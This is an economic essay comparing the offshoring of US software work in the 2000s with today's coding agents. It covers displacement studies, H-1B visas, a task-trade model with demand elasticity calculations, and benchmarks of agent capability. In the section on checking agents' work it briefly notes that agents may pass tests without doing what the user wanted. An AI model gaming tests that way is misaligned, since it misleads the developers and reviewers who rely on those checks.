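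The estimates also changed between versions of the research. A 2008 paper by the same economists, "Much Ado About Nothing", found very small effects, but they withdrew its conclusions in 2011. The estimates in the journal version, Liu and Trefler's *A sorted tale of globalization* (2019), are different again.

| Effect of ten years of rising imports | 2011 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Moves to lower-paid occupations | 20% to 23.4% | 21% to 28% |
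| Moves to higher-paid occupations | Up 0.7 points, not significant | 17% to 23% |
| Becoming unemployed | Up 0.9 points | Up 0.5 points, imprecise |
| Earnings | Down 2.3% for people who stayed | Down 1% on average for all white-collar workers |

In the published version, offshoring seems to have caused upheaval more than unemployment, with almost as many extra upward moves as downward ones. This fits better with the growth in software engineering jobs. Both versions show an increase in downward moves, and I would rely on that result most, though not on its exact size.

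### Why the pay of people who switched is hard to interpret

Suppose a programmer loses her job and becomes a support technician. Technicians earn less than programmers on average, but her pay won't necessarily fall by the difference between the averages. She may have been a weaker programmer than most, or she may be unusually good at dealing with customers.

In Liu and Trefler's 2011 data, people who moved down entered occupations that paid about 22% less, but their own pay fell only about 14% relative to that of people who stayed. They had about a third of a year less schooling and may have differed in ways the survey did not record.

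Economists call this sorting: people tend to end up in the occupations that reward what they are good at. Liu and Trefler wrote a worker's pay in occupation *k* as

ln W = ln w_k + φ_k h + (1 − φ_k) u

Here *w_k* is the occupation's basic rate of pay, *h* is skill that the survey can measure, such as schooling, and *u* is ability that it can't. The weight φ_k differs between occupations because some reward schooling more and others reward unmeasured ability more.

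If a worker stays in the same occupation, taking the difference between two years' pay removes *u*, her unmeasured ability, and leaves the change in the going rate. If she moves from occupation *k* to occupation *j*, the difference still includes (φ_k − φ_j)u. Her pay change then combines the effects of losing a better-paid job and of her unmeasured ability, which can't be separated using the survey.

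How much harm offshoring did depends partly on why programmers earned more. If programming paid people more than they could earn elsewhere, losing that work was costly. If programmers earned more mainly because they were good at programming, the people who left may have been those with the least to lose.

Liu and Trefler (2011) found that a downward move was associated with a 13.9% pay cut and an upward move with a 12.1% rise, assuming workers did not sort on unmeasured ability. When they allowed for sorting, they found no statistically significant effect of trade-induced moves on earnings. In a later draft of *A Sorted Tale of Globalization* (2017), they estimated similar losses under two different sets of assumptions about sorting, about 15% for people who moved down, but still found signs that workers sorted on unmeasured ability. They reported the same 15% loss in the published article,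 along with a 47% loss for people who became unemployed. Some of that 47% is presumably pay lost during weeks without a job rather than a lower wage afterwards.

In *Estimating the Impact of Trade and Offshoring on American Workers*, Ebenstein, Harrison and colleagues (2014) used an occupation's exposure to trade to predict who would leave it. They found that people who switched occupations because of trade lost 12 to 17 percentage points in real wages between 1984 and 2002. Many of those workers were leaving manufacturing, where high pay is more likely to come from having a "good job" than it is in services. Ebenstein and colleagues also could not fully separate the effects of trade from those of automation.

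A pay loss of around 15% for someone forced into a worse-paid occupation is therefore plausible but not established. It would hardly show in national averages, because if an extra 7 workers in every 100 each lost 15%, average pay would fall by about 1%.

### The warning about entry-level jobs

None of these studies could detect a graduate who never got a first job. Matloff warned about the loss of these first jobs in February 2006, in his attack on the ACM's report. Company representatives had been visiting his department at Davis, and some said that most entry-level software development jobs were going overseas. Some were advising their own children to avoid the field.

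The ACM expected growth in software architecture, product design, project management and consulting. Matloff replied that people start at the bottom and reach such jobs after perhaps ten years. "If the entry-level jobs are overseas, then those other jobs are unattainable," he wrote. He argued that people become consultants by gaining experience and contacts, not by training. He also dismissed retraining for displaced engineers, saying it led only to lower-level jobs such as technician.

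The reasoning is sound if the premise is true, but Matloff's evidence for the premise was what a few visitors had told him. Tambe and Hitt's finding that older IT workers were most at risk of losing their jobs doesn't show whether the warning was right, because the warning was about people who were never hired. A firm could dismiss its older programmers and stop recruiting new ones at the same time.

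If offshoring had closed the path to becoming an experienced developer, firms should have been running out of experienced developers by 2016, when someone who graduated in 2006 would have had ten years' experience. Instead, the number of developers in the household survey more than doubled between 2004 and 2019. Some of them came from abroad and some were former programmers, but it is hard to see how the occupation could have grown so much without many people starting their careers in it.

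Students took the warnings seriously. Matloff wrote that computer science enrolment had typically fallen 30% to 40% over five years. His own department had gone from 900 majors at the height of the boom to about 500, and applications to Carnegie Mellon had dropped from 3,200 to 2,000. A San Francisco Chronicle story that he reproduced cited a national decline of 7% in each of the previous two years. He said he and his colleagues enjoyed the smaller classes, while deans and department chairs were "absolutely panicked". The ACM thought the belief that there were no jobs itself threatened the industry by discouraging students.

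Enrolment began to recover in the late 2000s and passed its dot-com peak in the following decade. This counts against the idea that offshoring had permanently shut new graduates out of the profession, since students probably would not have kept choosing the subject for a decade if graduates could not find work. But enrolment reflects what students expect and lags behind the job market, so the recovery does not show how people who graduated between 2002 and 2005 fared. The slump may even have helped those who enrolled during it, because they had fewer classmates to compete with when they graduated.

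### Foreign programmers on US visas

American programmers competed with Indian programmers in the United States as well as offshore. Employers could bring in foreign programmers on the H-1B, a temporary visa for skilled workers that Congress created in 1990 with a limit of 65,000 a year. *The IT Boom and Other Unintended Consequences of Chasing the American Dream* (Khanna and Morales, 2024) reports that about two-thirds of these visas went to computing occupations in 1999. The foreign-born share of US computer scientists rose from 8.9% in 1994 to more than 20% in 2010, when more than half of those born abroad came from India.

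They also cite a government figure that 28% of programmer jobs went to H-1B holders in the late 1990s. This probably covers only the jobs employers were filling at the time, since even ten years later fewer than 28% of all computer scientists were foreign-born.

Matloff saw visas and offshoring as parts of the same problem. He argued that employers used the H-1B to hire young foreigners instead of older Americans. If he was right, older programmers could have struggled for that reason even at firms that sent no work abroad.

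Khanna and Morales argue that the visas also helped build the offshore industry. Computing jobs paid far more in the US than in India, so the chance of a visa gave Indian students a reason to study computing. Many more trained than could get visas, and those who stayed became the workforce of India's own IT firms. Others came home after some years in the US, bringing skills they had learned there. Growth in Indian engineering enrolment often followed changes in the visa limit. They also found that when 1% more people in an occupation left a region of India for the US, employment in that occupation in the region rose by 0.56%.

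To estimate the overall effect, they built a model of both economies and ran it with half as many Indian H-1B migrants between 1995 and 2010. Compared with that scenario, the actual visa programme had these effects by 2010:

- The US had 3.89% fewer native-born computer scientists, because some had switched to other occupations.
- US output of IT was 1% higher.
- Indian output of IT was 25% higher.

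The average worker in both countries was slightly better off, partly because software became cheaper, but US-born computer scientists were worse off. These results come from a model and depend on its assumptions about how easily people change occupation and how much immigrants add to innovation. The model did closely predict the response of Indian employment (0.59%, against 0.56% in the data), which it had not been fitted to match.

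The ACM predicted in 2006 that tighter visa rules would push more work offshore. Khanna and Morales's results suggest that tighter rules would have reduced offshoring in the long run, because fewer visas would have meant fewer Indians learning to program. Both may be right. A company that can't get a visa for an engineer this year may well hire her in Bengaluru instead, but she might never have trained as an engineer without the prospect of a visa.

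## Why did demand for software engineers survive offshoring?

Offshoring takes work away from people at home, but it also makes software cheaper, which increases sales and can create some work at home. US software employment grew in the long run, though on plausible numbers this scale effect probably didn't outweigh the losses. Working at a distance was expensive enough to keep much of the work at home, and demand for software also grew for reasons largely unrelated to offshoring.

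### Which tasks a firm moves

Most older theories of trade deal with finished goods. *Trading Tasks* (Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg, 2006) instead divides production into tasks, each of which a firm can do at home or abroad. Moving a task abroad saves on wages but takes extra labour, because people have to explain the work, wait for answers and correct misunderstandings. Some tasks require much more of this extra labour than others. Liu and Trefler based their study of white-collar workers on a simpler, single-industry version of the model.

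Suppose a programmer costs $60 an hour in the United States and $15 an hour in India. A US shoe shop that wants to accept mobile wallet payments would save money by offshoring any task that distance makes less than four times as long. Writing the code that checks whether a payment went through might take twice as long in India, so the shop would pay $30 for work that costs $60 in the United States. Working out the refund rules with the shop's accountants might take six times as long from India. The shop would keep that task in the United States, because offshoring it would raise the cost of each hour's work from $60 to $90.

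Liu and Trefler arrange the tasks from the easiest to move to the hardest, on a scale from 0 to 1. A firm moves every task up to the point *I*, where the cost is the same in both places:

w\* a\* β t(I) = w a

Here *w* and *w\** are the home and foreign wages, and *a* and *a\** are the labour a task needs in each country before counting the cost of distance. The term *t(i)* is the extra labour that distance adds for task *i*, and *β* is how hard it is to work remotely in general. Cheap data links lower *β*, so *I* rises. If *Q* is the amount the industry produces, home employment is

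L = a(1 − I)Q

Offshoring reduces 1 − *I*, the share of tasks left at home, so domestic employment falls unless output, *Q*, rises enough to offset this. A rise in *Q* creates work in the tasks that stay, but people whose tasks move have to find other work. This fits the growth in software developer jobs and the decline in programmer jobs.

Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg concluded that offshoring can raise the wages of the workers whose tasks move. When remote work gets cheaper, firms save on the tasks they have already moved as well as on the new ones. This has the same effect as making their home workers more productive, so firms expand and compete to hire them. Wages can still fall overall, because displaced workers look for jobs and the goods that use the most of their labour may fall in price. The gain is small at first but can exceed these losses once firms have moved many tasks. The model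 assumes that everyone who loses work finds another job, so it explains wages but can't show whether a profession shrinks.

### How much more software customers would have to buy

To answer that, we can hold wages fixed and assume that the price of software equals its labour cost and that demand elasticity is constant. Let *c* be the average cost of a moved task, including the cost of distance, as a fraction of its cost at home. If software used to cost 1, it now costs 1 − *I* + *Ic*. Each unit needs only 1 − *I* as much home labour as before, so output has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *I*) to keep home employment level. The elasticity that achieves this is

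ε = ln(1 − I) / ln(1 − I + Ic)

If *I* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.6, 30% of the tasks move offshore and cost 40% less, so the price falls by 12%, to 0.7 + 0.18 = 0.88 of its original level. Only 70% of the tasks stay at home, so output has to rise by 43% (1/0.7 ≈ 1.43) to keep home employment unchanged. A 12% price cut raises demand that much only if the elasticity is about 2.8. With an elasticity of 1, output would rise by 14% and home employment would fall by about 20%.

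The required elasticity is high because much of the saving on home labour goes to offshore staff. Home workers lose 30% of the work on each unit, but the price falls by only 12%.

The result does not depend much on how many tasks move. If 10% move instead of 30%, the elasticity needed is still 2.6. The cost of offshore work matters much more. *Explaining Variations in Client Extra Costs between Software Projects Offshored to India* (Dibbern, Winkler and Heinzl, 2008) cites studies in which successful projects saved 20% to 50%, which would put *c* between 0.5 and 0.8. About half of the projects saved nothing or cost more.

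| Cost of offshore work relative to home (c) | Price after 30% of tasks move | Elasticity needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 2.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.88 | 2.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 5.8 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | No elasticity is high enough |

If labour makes up only half the price of software, the price in the main example falls by 6% instead of 12%, and the elasticity needed is again 5.8. It is higher still if software companies keep part of the saving as profit. Assuming fixed wages, however, overstates the elasticity needed, because in reality home pay would fall a little and firms would therefore keep some tasks at home.

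*Revisiting the Employment Impact of Offshoring* (Wright, 2013) estimated both effects for US manufacturing between 2001 and 2007. Across 464 industries, the extra output from cheaper production made up for 69% of the jobs that offshoring directly eliminated. The net loss was 69,000 production jobs, out of 1.2 million that disappeared in those years. An elasticity of about 2 would produce a similar result in the software example. However, these estimates are for factories, and software firms may respond differently.

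The number of programmers and developers in the US grew 53% between 2000 and 2019. If 30% of the tasks had moved abroad, output would have had to more than double to produce that growth. Offshoring alone could have caused that increase in output only if the elasticity of demand was about 6. With an elasticity of 1, demand would have had to nearly double for other reasons.

Several developments may explain why demand survived offshoring. The web gave almost every business a reason to pay for new kinds of software. Smartphones created a market for apps. Cloud computing, which lets companies rent computers over the internet, allowed small firms to sell software without buying servers. American companies also sell their software abroad, so growth in other countries created work in the United States. All of these led customers to want more software at the same price. Better programming tools also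 lowered the price of software without sending any work abroad.

The timing fits, since about five-sixths of the increase in developers between 2000 and 2019 came after 2007, the year of the first iPhone. But these changes overlapped with each other and with the recovery from the 2008 financial crisis, so timing alone can't show how much each contributed.

In Liu and Trefler's model, stronger demand raises both home employment and imports, because a busy industry needs more labour at home and abroad. Offshoring and US software jobs grew at the same time, but this does not prove that one caused the other.

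### What kept work at home

Firms also left a lot of the work where it was. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg cite research suggesting that tasks are easiest to move when someone can write the instructions down as rules, and harder to move when they depend on tacit knowledge that people pick up by working together.

Dibbern and colleagues saw this in six projects that a large German financial company had given to Indian contractors. They interviewed 27 people across both sides and looked for costs the company bore beyond the contractors' bills. These came from writing specifications, explaining the business, coordinating the work and checking it. The company had not recorded the hours its staff spent on these tasks, so the researchers rated the extra costs from the interviews.

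The best-supported reason for high costs was that only local staff had some of the necessary knowledge. One project was to rebuild an account system more than 25 years old, with business rules that even the department using it had forgotten. The contractor was supposed to do 60% of the work but, according to a manager, did only 30%, so *I* in the model was half what the company had expected. On another project, a manager estimated that 60% of the necessary knowledge was on paper and the rest was "in the people's heads". The project with the lowest extra costs, by contrast, was mostly standard upgrades to operating systems and databases, and the contractor's project leader had worked with the company before.

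Coordination could use up most of the wage saving. The manager of a billing project said it needed three additional people in Germany, at a cost of about €600,000, to work with an offshore team of six. At that ratio, offshoring saves money only if an offshore engineer costs less than half as much as one at home. If an offshore engineer cost 30% as much, *c* would be 0.8.

The formula also wrongly counts all of *c* as work done abroad, when people at home do some of it. If we count those three people as home engineers, moving 30% of the tasks reduces home labour per unit by only 15%, and the elasticity needed falls from 5.8 to 2.6. High coordination costs therefore protect home jobs directly, but they also leave little of the saving for customers.

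#### Unclear specifications and rework

Clients often can't say exactly what they want, even when the programmers are in the same building. *AI Coding Is Based on a Faulty Premise*, a programmer's essay from 2025, cites a 1995 Standish Group report which found that almost a third of software projects were cancelled and only one in six finished on time and on budget. According to the essay, any projects that succeeded did so because teams ignored obviously wrong instructions and talked to each other until the pieces fitted together.

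Distance makes these informal repairs harder. In a case study of a project spread over several sites, Herbsleb and Grinter found that the hardest part was putting the components together, largely because informal communication had broken down. At the German company, managers complained that Indian staff followed specifications without questioning them, so mistakes were found late. The software was worse than expected in five of the six projects, and German staff spent more time than planned finding errors. Dibbern and colleagues, who were German or educated in Germany, acknowledge that this could have influenced their view of the cultural differences.

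#### Delays and time zones

*An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development* (Herbsleb and Mockus, 2003) used records of code changes from two departments of a telecommunications company. In the first, changes took an average of 5 days when everyone involved worked at one site and 12.7 days when they were spread over several. In the second, the averages were 7 and 18 days. Developers in the first department reported waiting for information or a decision from their own site about as often as from other sites, but the wait was 0.9 days within a site and 2.4 days across sites. Changes across sites also involved more people, which appears to explain much of the delay. These are calendar days, not hours of work, so the cost may not have risen by the same factor.

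Time zones may have mattered less than distance. Most staff in the first department were in Britain and Germany, an hour apart, while the second was split between the American Midwest and Ireland, six hours apart. In both, work took about 2.5 times as long when it was done across sites. Dibbern and colleagues found no evidence that time zones caused extra costs, although people on both sides wanted to meet in person more often. But Germany is at most four and a half hours behind India, while California is at least twelve and a half hours behind, so an American client could have had more trouble.

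Some of these difficulties also arise within a single country. Herbsleb and Mockus cite research showing that engineers whose offices were more than about 30 metres apart talked almost as rarely as engineers many miles apart. A company that already had its developers in different buildings may have lost little by putting some of them in Bengaluru.

#### Staff turnover and wages

When someone leaves an offshore team, the client has to explain the business again to a replacement. A contractor's project manager told Dibbern and colleagues that average turnover in India was about 30% a year. At that rate, a team of six would lose almost two people a year. On the billing project, a key person left after long training and took her knowledge with her. Contractors also moved experienced staff to other clients. But the project to rebuild the old account system had high extra costs even though its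 turnover was only 7% to 8%, so turnover was not the main problem everywhere.

Rising wages in India should also have slowed offshoring. Liu and Trefler's model leaves this out because it assumes that firms can hire any number of people abroad at the same wage. That is hard to believe, because the offshoring industries in India and China were expected to grow by 20% to 30% a year, according to Aspray and colleagues. At that rate they would double in about three to four years, and employers would have to compete for staff.

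Even so, rising wages take a long time to remove a large cost advantage. Suppose an Indian engineer costs 30% as much as an American one, and managing the work from a distance adds another 30% of the American's cost. If pay rises 10% a year in India and 3% in the United States, offshoring continues to save money for about 13 years. In reality it has stayed attractive for longer, since companies still run large captive centres in India, though they also go there for skills.

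Companies often did not know whether offshoring was saving them money. The German company set targets for its projects, but two managers said nobody had later checked the results. Checking them would not have been easy. Levenson (2009), in *Measuring the Productivity of Software Development in a Globally Distributed Company*, studied a company with software teams in the United States, Europe and India, and found it difficult to measure any one site's productivity because the finished product combined components from several sites.

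### Whether customers already had enough software

A lower price increases sales a lot only if people have many uses for the product that they can't yet afford. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) used this idea to explain why US cotton mills, steelworks and car factories added jobs for decades while machines replaced human labour, and then lost jobs.

When cloth was expensive, people bought only the clothes they needed most. As it got cheaper, they bought more clothes, and then curtains. Output per worker in cotton textiles rose almost thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but consumption rose a hundredfold, so the mills needed more people. Eventually most customers had all the cloth they wanted, and further price cuts hardly increased sales. US producers of cotton and synthetic cloth had more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011.

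In Bessen's model, the price is *w*/*A*, where *w* is the wage and *A* is output per worker. If *A* rises by 1%, the price falls by 1% and customers buy *ε* percent more, where *ε* is the elasticity of demand, but each unit needs 1% less labour. Employment therefore changes by *ε* − 1 percent, so it grows if *ε* is above 1. This is the offshoring formula with *c* = 0. Employment can grow at a lower elasticity than under offshoring because the whole saving goes to customers instead of partly paying for a substitute. This difference also matters for coding agents.

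Bessen estimated how the elasticity changed in each industry:

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

He calls these estimates "very rough". His model fits the history closely, but a smooth curve is easy to fit to a series that changes steadily for a century. The model also leaves out competing products and recessions, and includes no estimate for software.

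Still, the figures help to show how strongly demand for software would have had to respond to price. In the main offshoring example, employment stays level at an elasticity of 2.8. Demand for steel in 1860 and cars in 1910 was at least that elastic, but demand for cotton in 1810 was not. Cheap offshore labour alone could therefore have sustained software employment only if buyers responded to price as strongly as they did in the early years of the steel or car industry.

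Software in 2000 was probably closer to the beginning of this process than to the end. Bessen expects demand to be elastic when a technology meets large unmet needs for people who want different things from it. Software fit that description well in 2000, when many shops had no way to sell online. But the later growth in jobs does not prove that demand was elastic, because new uses such as smartphone apps would have increased demand even if prices had stayed the same.

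New uses can also delay the point at which customers have enough software. A company with a working payroll system won't buy a second one just because the price drops by 12%, but it may want a website and, a few years later, an app. The market for each kind of software can become saturated while the industry keeps growing. Bessen allows for this when he notes that new technology may create products that change the pattern of demand.

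Jobs in mature industries were less protected when foreign competition arrived. Employment in US textiles after 1995 and in steel after 1982 fell below what Bessen's model predicted, which he attributes to globalisation. By then demand for both products barely responded to price, so cheaper imports could not create much extra work in the US.

Strong demand for a product helps workers only while making it still requires them. Bessen points out that if a technology takes over every task in an occupation, more demand creates no jobs in it. Offshoring was far from taking over every software task, because people in the home country still had to decide what to build, explain it and check the work that came back.

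## How does a coding agent differ from an offshore team?

A company that gives work to coding agents still has to decide what it wants, explain it and check what comes back, as it did with an offshore team. The main differences are the price and the speed of improvement. On plausible assumptions, an agent costs a tenth as much as an offshore engineer. New models that can handle longer tasks come out every few months. The low price makes it easier for extra demand to make up for the lost work, but far more work may be lost as agents improve.

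| | Offshore team | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the work it takes over | 50% to 80% of the home cost in successful projects | Perhaps 5%, before human checking |
| Turnaround | About 2.5 times as long as at a single site | Minutes to hours, then a wait for a reviewer |
| Growth in supply | 20% to 30% a year | Almost immediate for one firm, if it has enough reviewers |
| Specification | Detailed and written in advance | Short for routine work, but the agent guesses at whatever is missing |
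| Knowledge of the code | Builds up over months and leaves with the staff | Comes from reading the code and records each time |
| Reliability | Software worse than expected in five of six German projects | About 50% on well-defined tasks that take a person up to 27 hours |
| Accountability | The contractor answers to the client under a contract | The client's own staff answer for what they approve |
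| Improvement | Gradual, as staff gain experience | A better model every few months |

### Price, speed and supply

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. Fable 5.2, a leading model, costs $8 per million tokens that it reads and $40 per million that it writes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Suppose an agent does coding that would take a programmer ten hours at $60 an hour, or $600. If the agent reads two million tokens and writes 350,000, the bill is $30, or 5% of the programmer's cost. An Indian engineer who costs $15 an hour and takes twice as long as the programmer would cost $300. These token counts are illustrative, and an agent that keeps trying fixes that fail could use many times more.

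As offshore teams gained skills, their wages rose, whereas coding agents have been getting cheaper as they become more capable. Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that the new model is 20% cheaper than the previous version, which cost $10 and $50 per million tokens. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, judged the new model "a substantial step above" that version on tasks whose results a computer can check.

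Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look fewer things up. But much of the delay in distributed projects came from waiting for other people, and agents don't remove all of that waiting. If a change used to take three days to write and two to get through review, an agent that writes it in an hour cuts the total from five days to a little over two.

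Offshore firms could grow only as fast as they could recruit and train engineers. A company that can pay for the computing can start ten more coding agents the same afternoon, though finding ten more people to review their work takes longer.

### How long a task an agent can finish

METR measures the difficulty of a software task by how long it takes a skilled person. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results, which we can write as

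P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *β* is how sharply the agent's success rate drops as tasks get longer. The time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

In METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimate that the best public models have a time horizon of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, so the best models of November 2027 would have a horizon of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

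METR compares its tasks to work for a new hire or freelance contractor who has never seen the project before, so a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can replace an engineer for three days. The horizon is a fair guide to how an agent compares with an offshore contractor's staff in their first week, but a poor one to how it compares with a project leader who has worked with the client for years.

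Retrying a failed task also doesn't always work, even when an agent succeeds half the time overall. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an older model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. An engineer who hands over a task may not know in advance which group it belongs to.

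The exact number of hours is uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released early in the year, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had too few long tasks to be more precise, and the November report added more. The growth rate seems more certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, though the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

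But the doublings are not equal steps in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A more serious limitation is that most of the tasks are well specified and a computer can score the result. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. The new report included some open-ended work, such as designing evaluations for METR's own researchers, who found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

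Evidence from inside companies also suggests that agents handle less real work than benchmark results imply. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. For an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios depend partly on the extrapolation, so they don't show that METR's own measurements are wrong by that much. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

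### Whether a maintainer would accept the code

The people who maintain a project may reject code even if it passes every test. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) set out to measure whether maintainers would merge an agent's change (accept it into the project). The researchers work at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin.

For Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. They wrote criteria for correctness and design, some of them "blocking". A change that fails a blocking criterion scores zero, and any other change gets a weighted score based on the criteria it meets.

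Anthropic reports a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison. The share of changes that passed all the blocking criteria must be at least that high and could be well above it, because a change that passes them can still lose points on the other criteria. The score is therefore not the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. Still, with a score this far below 100%, a company that merged everything its agents wrote would be taking a large risk.

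Cheaper models may save less than the difference in price. The second version of one benchmark has larger tasks and more blocking criteria than the first. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, while the score of Kimi K3, a cheaper Chinese model, fell from 44.2% to 17.7%.

Cognition does not report a score for human developers, which would be the most useful figure for comparing agents with an offshore team. In 80% of the tasks, its reference solution differs from the change the project accepted, and reviewers often found edge cases that the accepted change had missed. Ordinary professional work might therefore also score well below 100%.

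The test is also a poor measure of how maintainable code will be over time. In *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle*, Bhati (2026) argues that agents tend to write too much code and to patch problems locally, because producing code takes little effort and redesigning a whole system takes a lot. A project could accept fifty such changes, each acceptable on its own, and end up with software that is hard to maintain.

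### Knowledge of the code and responsibility for it

An offshore engineer may need months to learn a client's system, while an agent can search all the code and its change history in minutes. But the agent starts each task without what it worked out in the last one, unless someone has saved that in a file it reads.

*The Factory Model* (Osmani, 2026) suggests asking whether a new engineer could understand why the code looks as it does from the documentation and past changes alone. If not, agents will struggle too. They would presumably have struggled with the German project, where much of the knowledge was in people's heads. Agents are better than an offshore team at finding written information, but they have no obvious advantage when nobody has written it down.

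Responsibility for mistakes also differs. If a contractor's code charges a shop's customers twice, the contract may let the shop withhold payment or make the contractor fix the code. If an agent makes the same mistake, the AI company still charges for the tokens, and the shop's developer who approved the change has to explain what went wrong.

Bhati considers governance the least developed part of agent systems and a growing obstacle to their use in large companies. Governance includes permissions, audit logs and rules for sensitive operations. One proposal is to decide in advance which actions an agent may take alone and who must approve the others. Until companies trust such arrangements, they will need people to approve important changes even when the agent's code is good.

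### What the lower price does to demand

The formula for offshoring also works for agents if *I* is the share of the work they take over and *c* is their cost relative to a person's. Suppose agents take over 60% of the work at 5% of the cost. Software that used to cost 1 now costs 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.43, and the demand elasticity that keeps employment level is

ε = ln 0.4 / ln 0.43 ≈ 1.1

Customers would have to buy 2.5 times as much software, compared with 1.43 times in the main offshoring example. But the elasticity needed is much lower than the 2.8 for offshoring, because the price falls by 57% instead of 12%. Almost all the savings on engineers reach customers, as in Bessen's cotton mills.

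The result is much less favourable if coding labour makes up only half the price of software and the other half, such as sales and servers, stays the same. The price then falls only to 0.715 of its old level, and the elasticity needed rises to about 2.7, nearly as high as for offshoring.

Neither calculation includes the time people spend checking the agents' work. If checking takes a fifth as long as doing the work once did, each unit of software needs 0.52 of the old labour instead of 0.4. Output has to rise to 1.9 times its old level instead of 2.5 times. The required elasticity stays at about 1.1 because the price also falls less.

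The formula becomes less useful as agents approach taking over everything. The table keeps *c* at 0.05 and leaves out checking.

| Share of work that agents take over (I) | Increase in output needed | Elasticity if labour is the whole price | Elasticity if labour is half the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.5 times | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 10 times | 1.2 | 4.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 times | 1.6 | 7.2 |
| 1 | No increase is enough | None is high enough | None is high enough |

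The price can't fall below what the agents cost, but the human work in each unit keeps shrinking towards zero. At *I* = 0.9, an elasticity of 1.2 has to hold while sales grow tenfold. Bessen found that elasticity drops as customers get enough of a product, so it probably wouldn't stay constant over such a large increase. At *I* = 1, extra demand creates work only for agents.

### Is this outsourcing again?

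*The GPU Is the New Bangalore*, a post by the programmer who blogs as Ayende, argues that working with a coding agent is like working with an offshore team. Good results from offshoring depended on saying exactly what you wanted, in more detail than "I need a login system", and then reading the code that came back. Ayende now sends requirements to a graphics processor (GPU) instead of a team overseas, and finds that both steps are still necessary.

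The evidence on specifications mostly supports this. Cognition reports that models follow long, careful instructions very well but have trouble with constraints that nobody stated. For example, one of its criteria checks whether an agent told about a bug in one part of the code also fixes the same bug in a similar part. Managers at the German company had similarly complained about Indian contractors who did only what the specification said.

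But a vague request wastes less time when a coding agent returns its first attempt within the hour. The developer can see what she forgot to mention and try again, whereas an offshore team might have spent weeks on the wrong thing. Sometimes an existing program can serve as much of the specification. In O'Connell's *MirrorCode* (2026), a test from Epoch AI, AI rebuilds entire programs without seeing the original source code.

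The argument about checking is more convincing. Osmani, who is much more enthusiastic about agents than Ayende, also thinks the bottleneck is now verifying code rather than writing it. Agents' output often looks good enough to pass a casual review, so reviewers need more skill than before. Agents may also find ways to pass the tests without doing what the user wanted, so Osmani recommends writing the tests first. The FrontierCode scores suggest that this caution is justified. But agents can take over some of the checking. One that Cognition used to audit its tasks found a security hole in code that an open-source project had already accepted.

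Blodgett goes further in *Copilot Is Outsourcing 2.0*, predicting that AI would bring only modest savings because writing code is a small part of an engineer's work. Executives in the 2000s had hoped to replace their engineers with cheaper ones abroad, and they too saved only a modest amount. If agents could do only 30% of the work, even free agents would cut labour costs by no more than 30%. But Blodgett was writing in 2025 about tools like Copilot, and agents now also plan changes, run tests and fix what fails. Coordination used up much of the saving from offshoring, but an agent at 5% of the cost leaves much more room for such expenses.

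The best reason to doubt the analogy is how quickly agents improve. Indian engineers also moved on to harder work, but over a decade or more. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people one of two models and gave them eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Anthropic had released the two models a few months apart. The study covered a single task with an easily measured result, but probably no offshore team has improved that much in a few months.

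Companies that offshored could learn which tasks to keep at home and rely on that knowledge for years. With agents, a limit that a company finds may disappear within months. Progress has been fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, because AI developers can train models on huge numbers of scored attempts. Judgement about what to build is harder to score, and companies had also found it hard to send abroad. So agents and offshore teams may leave people with similar work for now, though that work could shrink much faster with agents.

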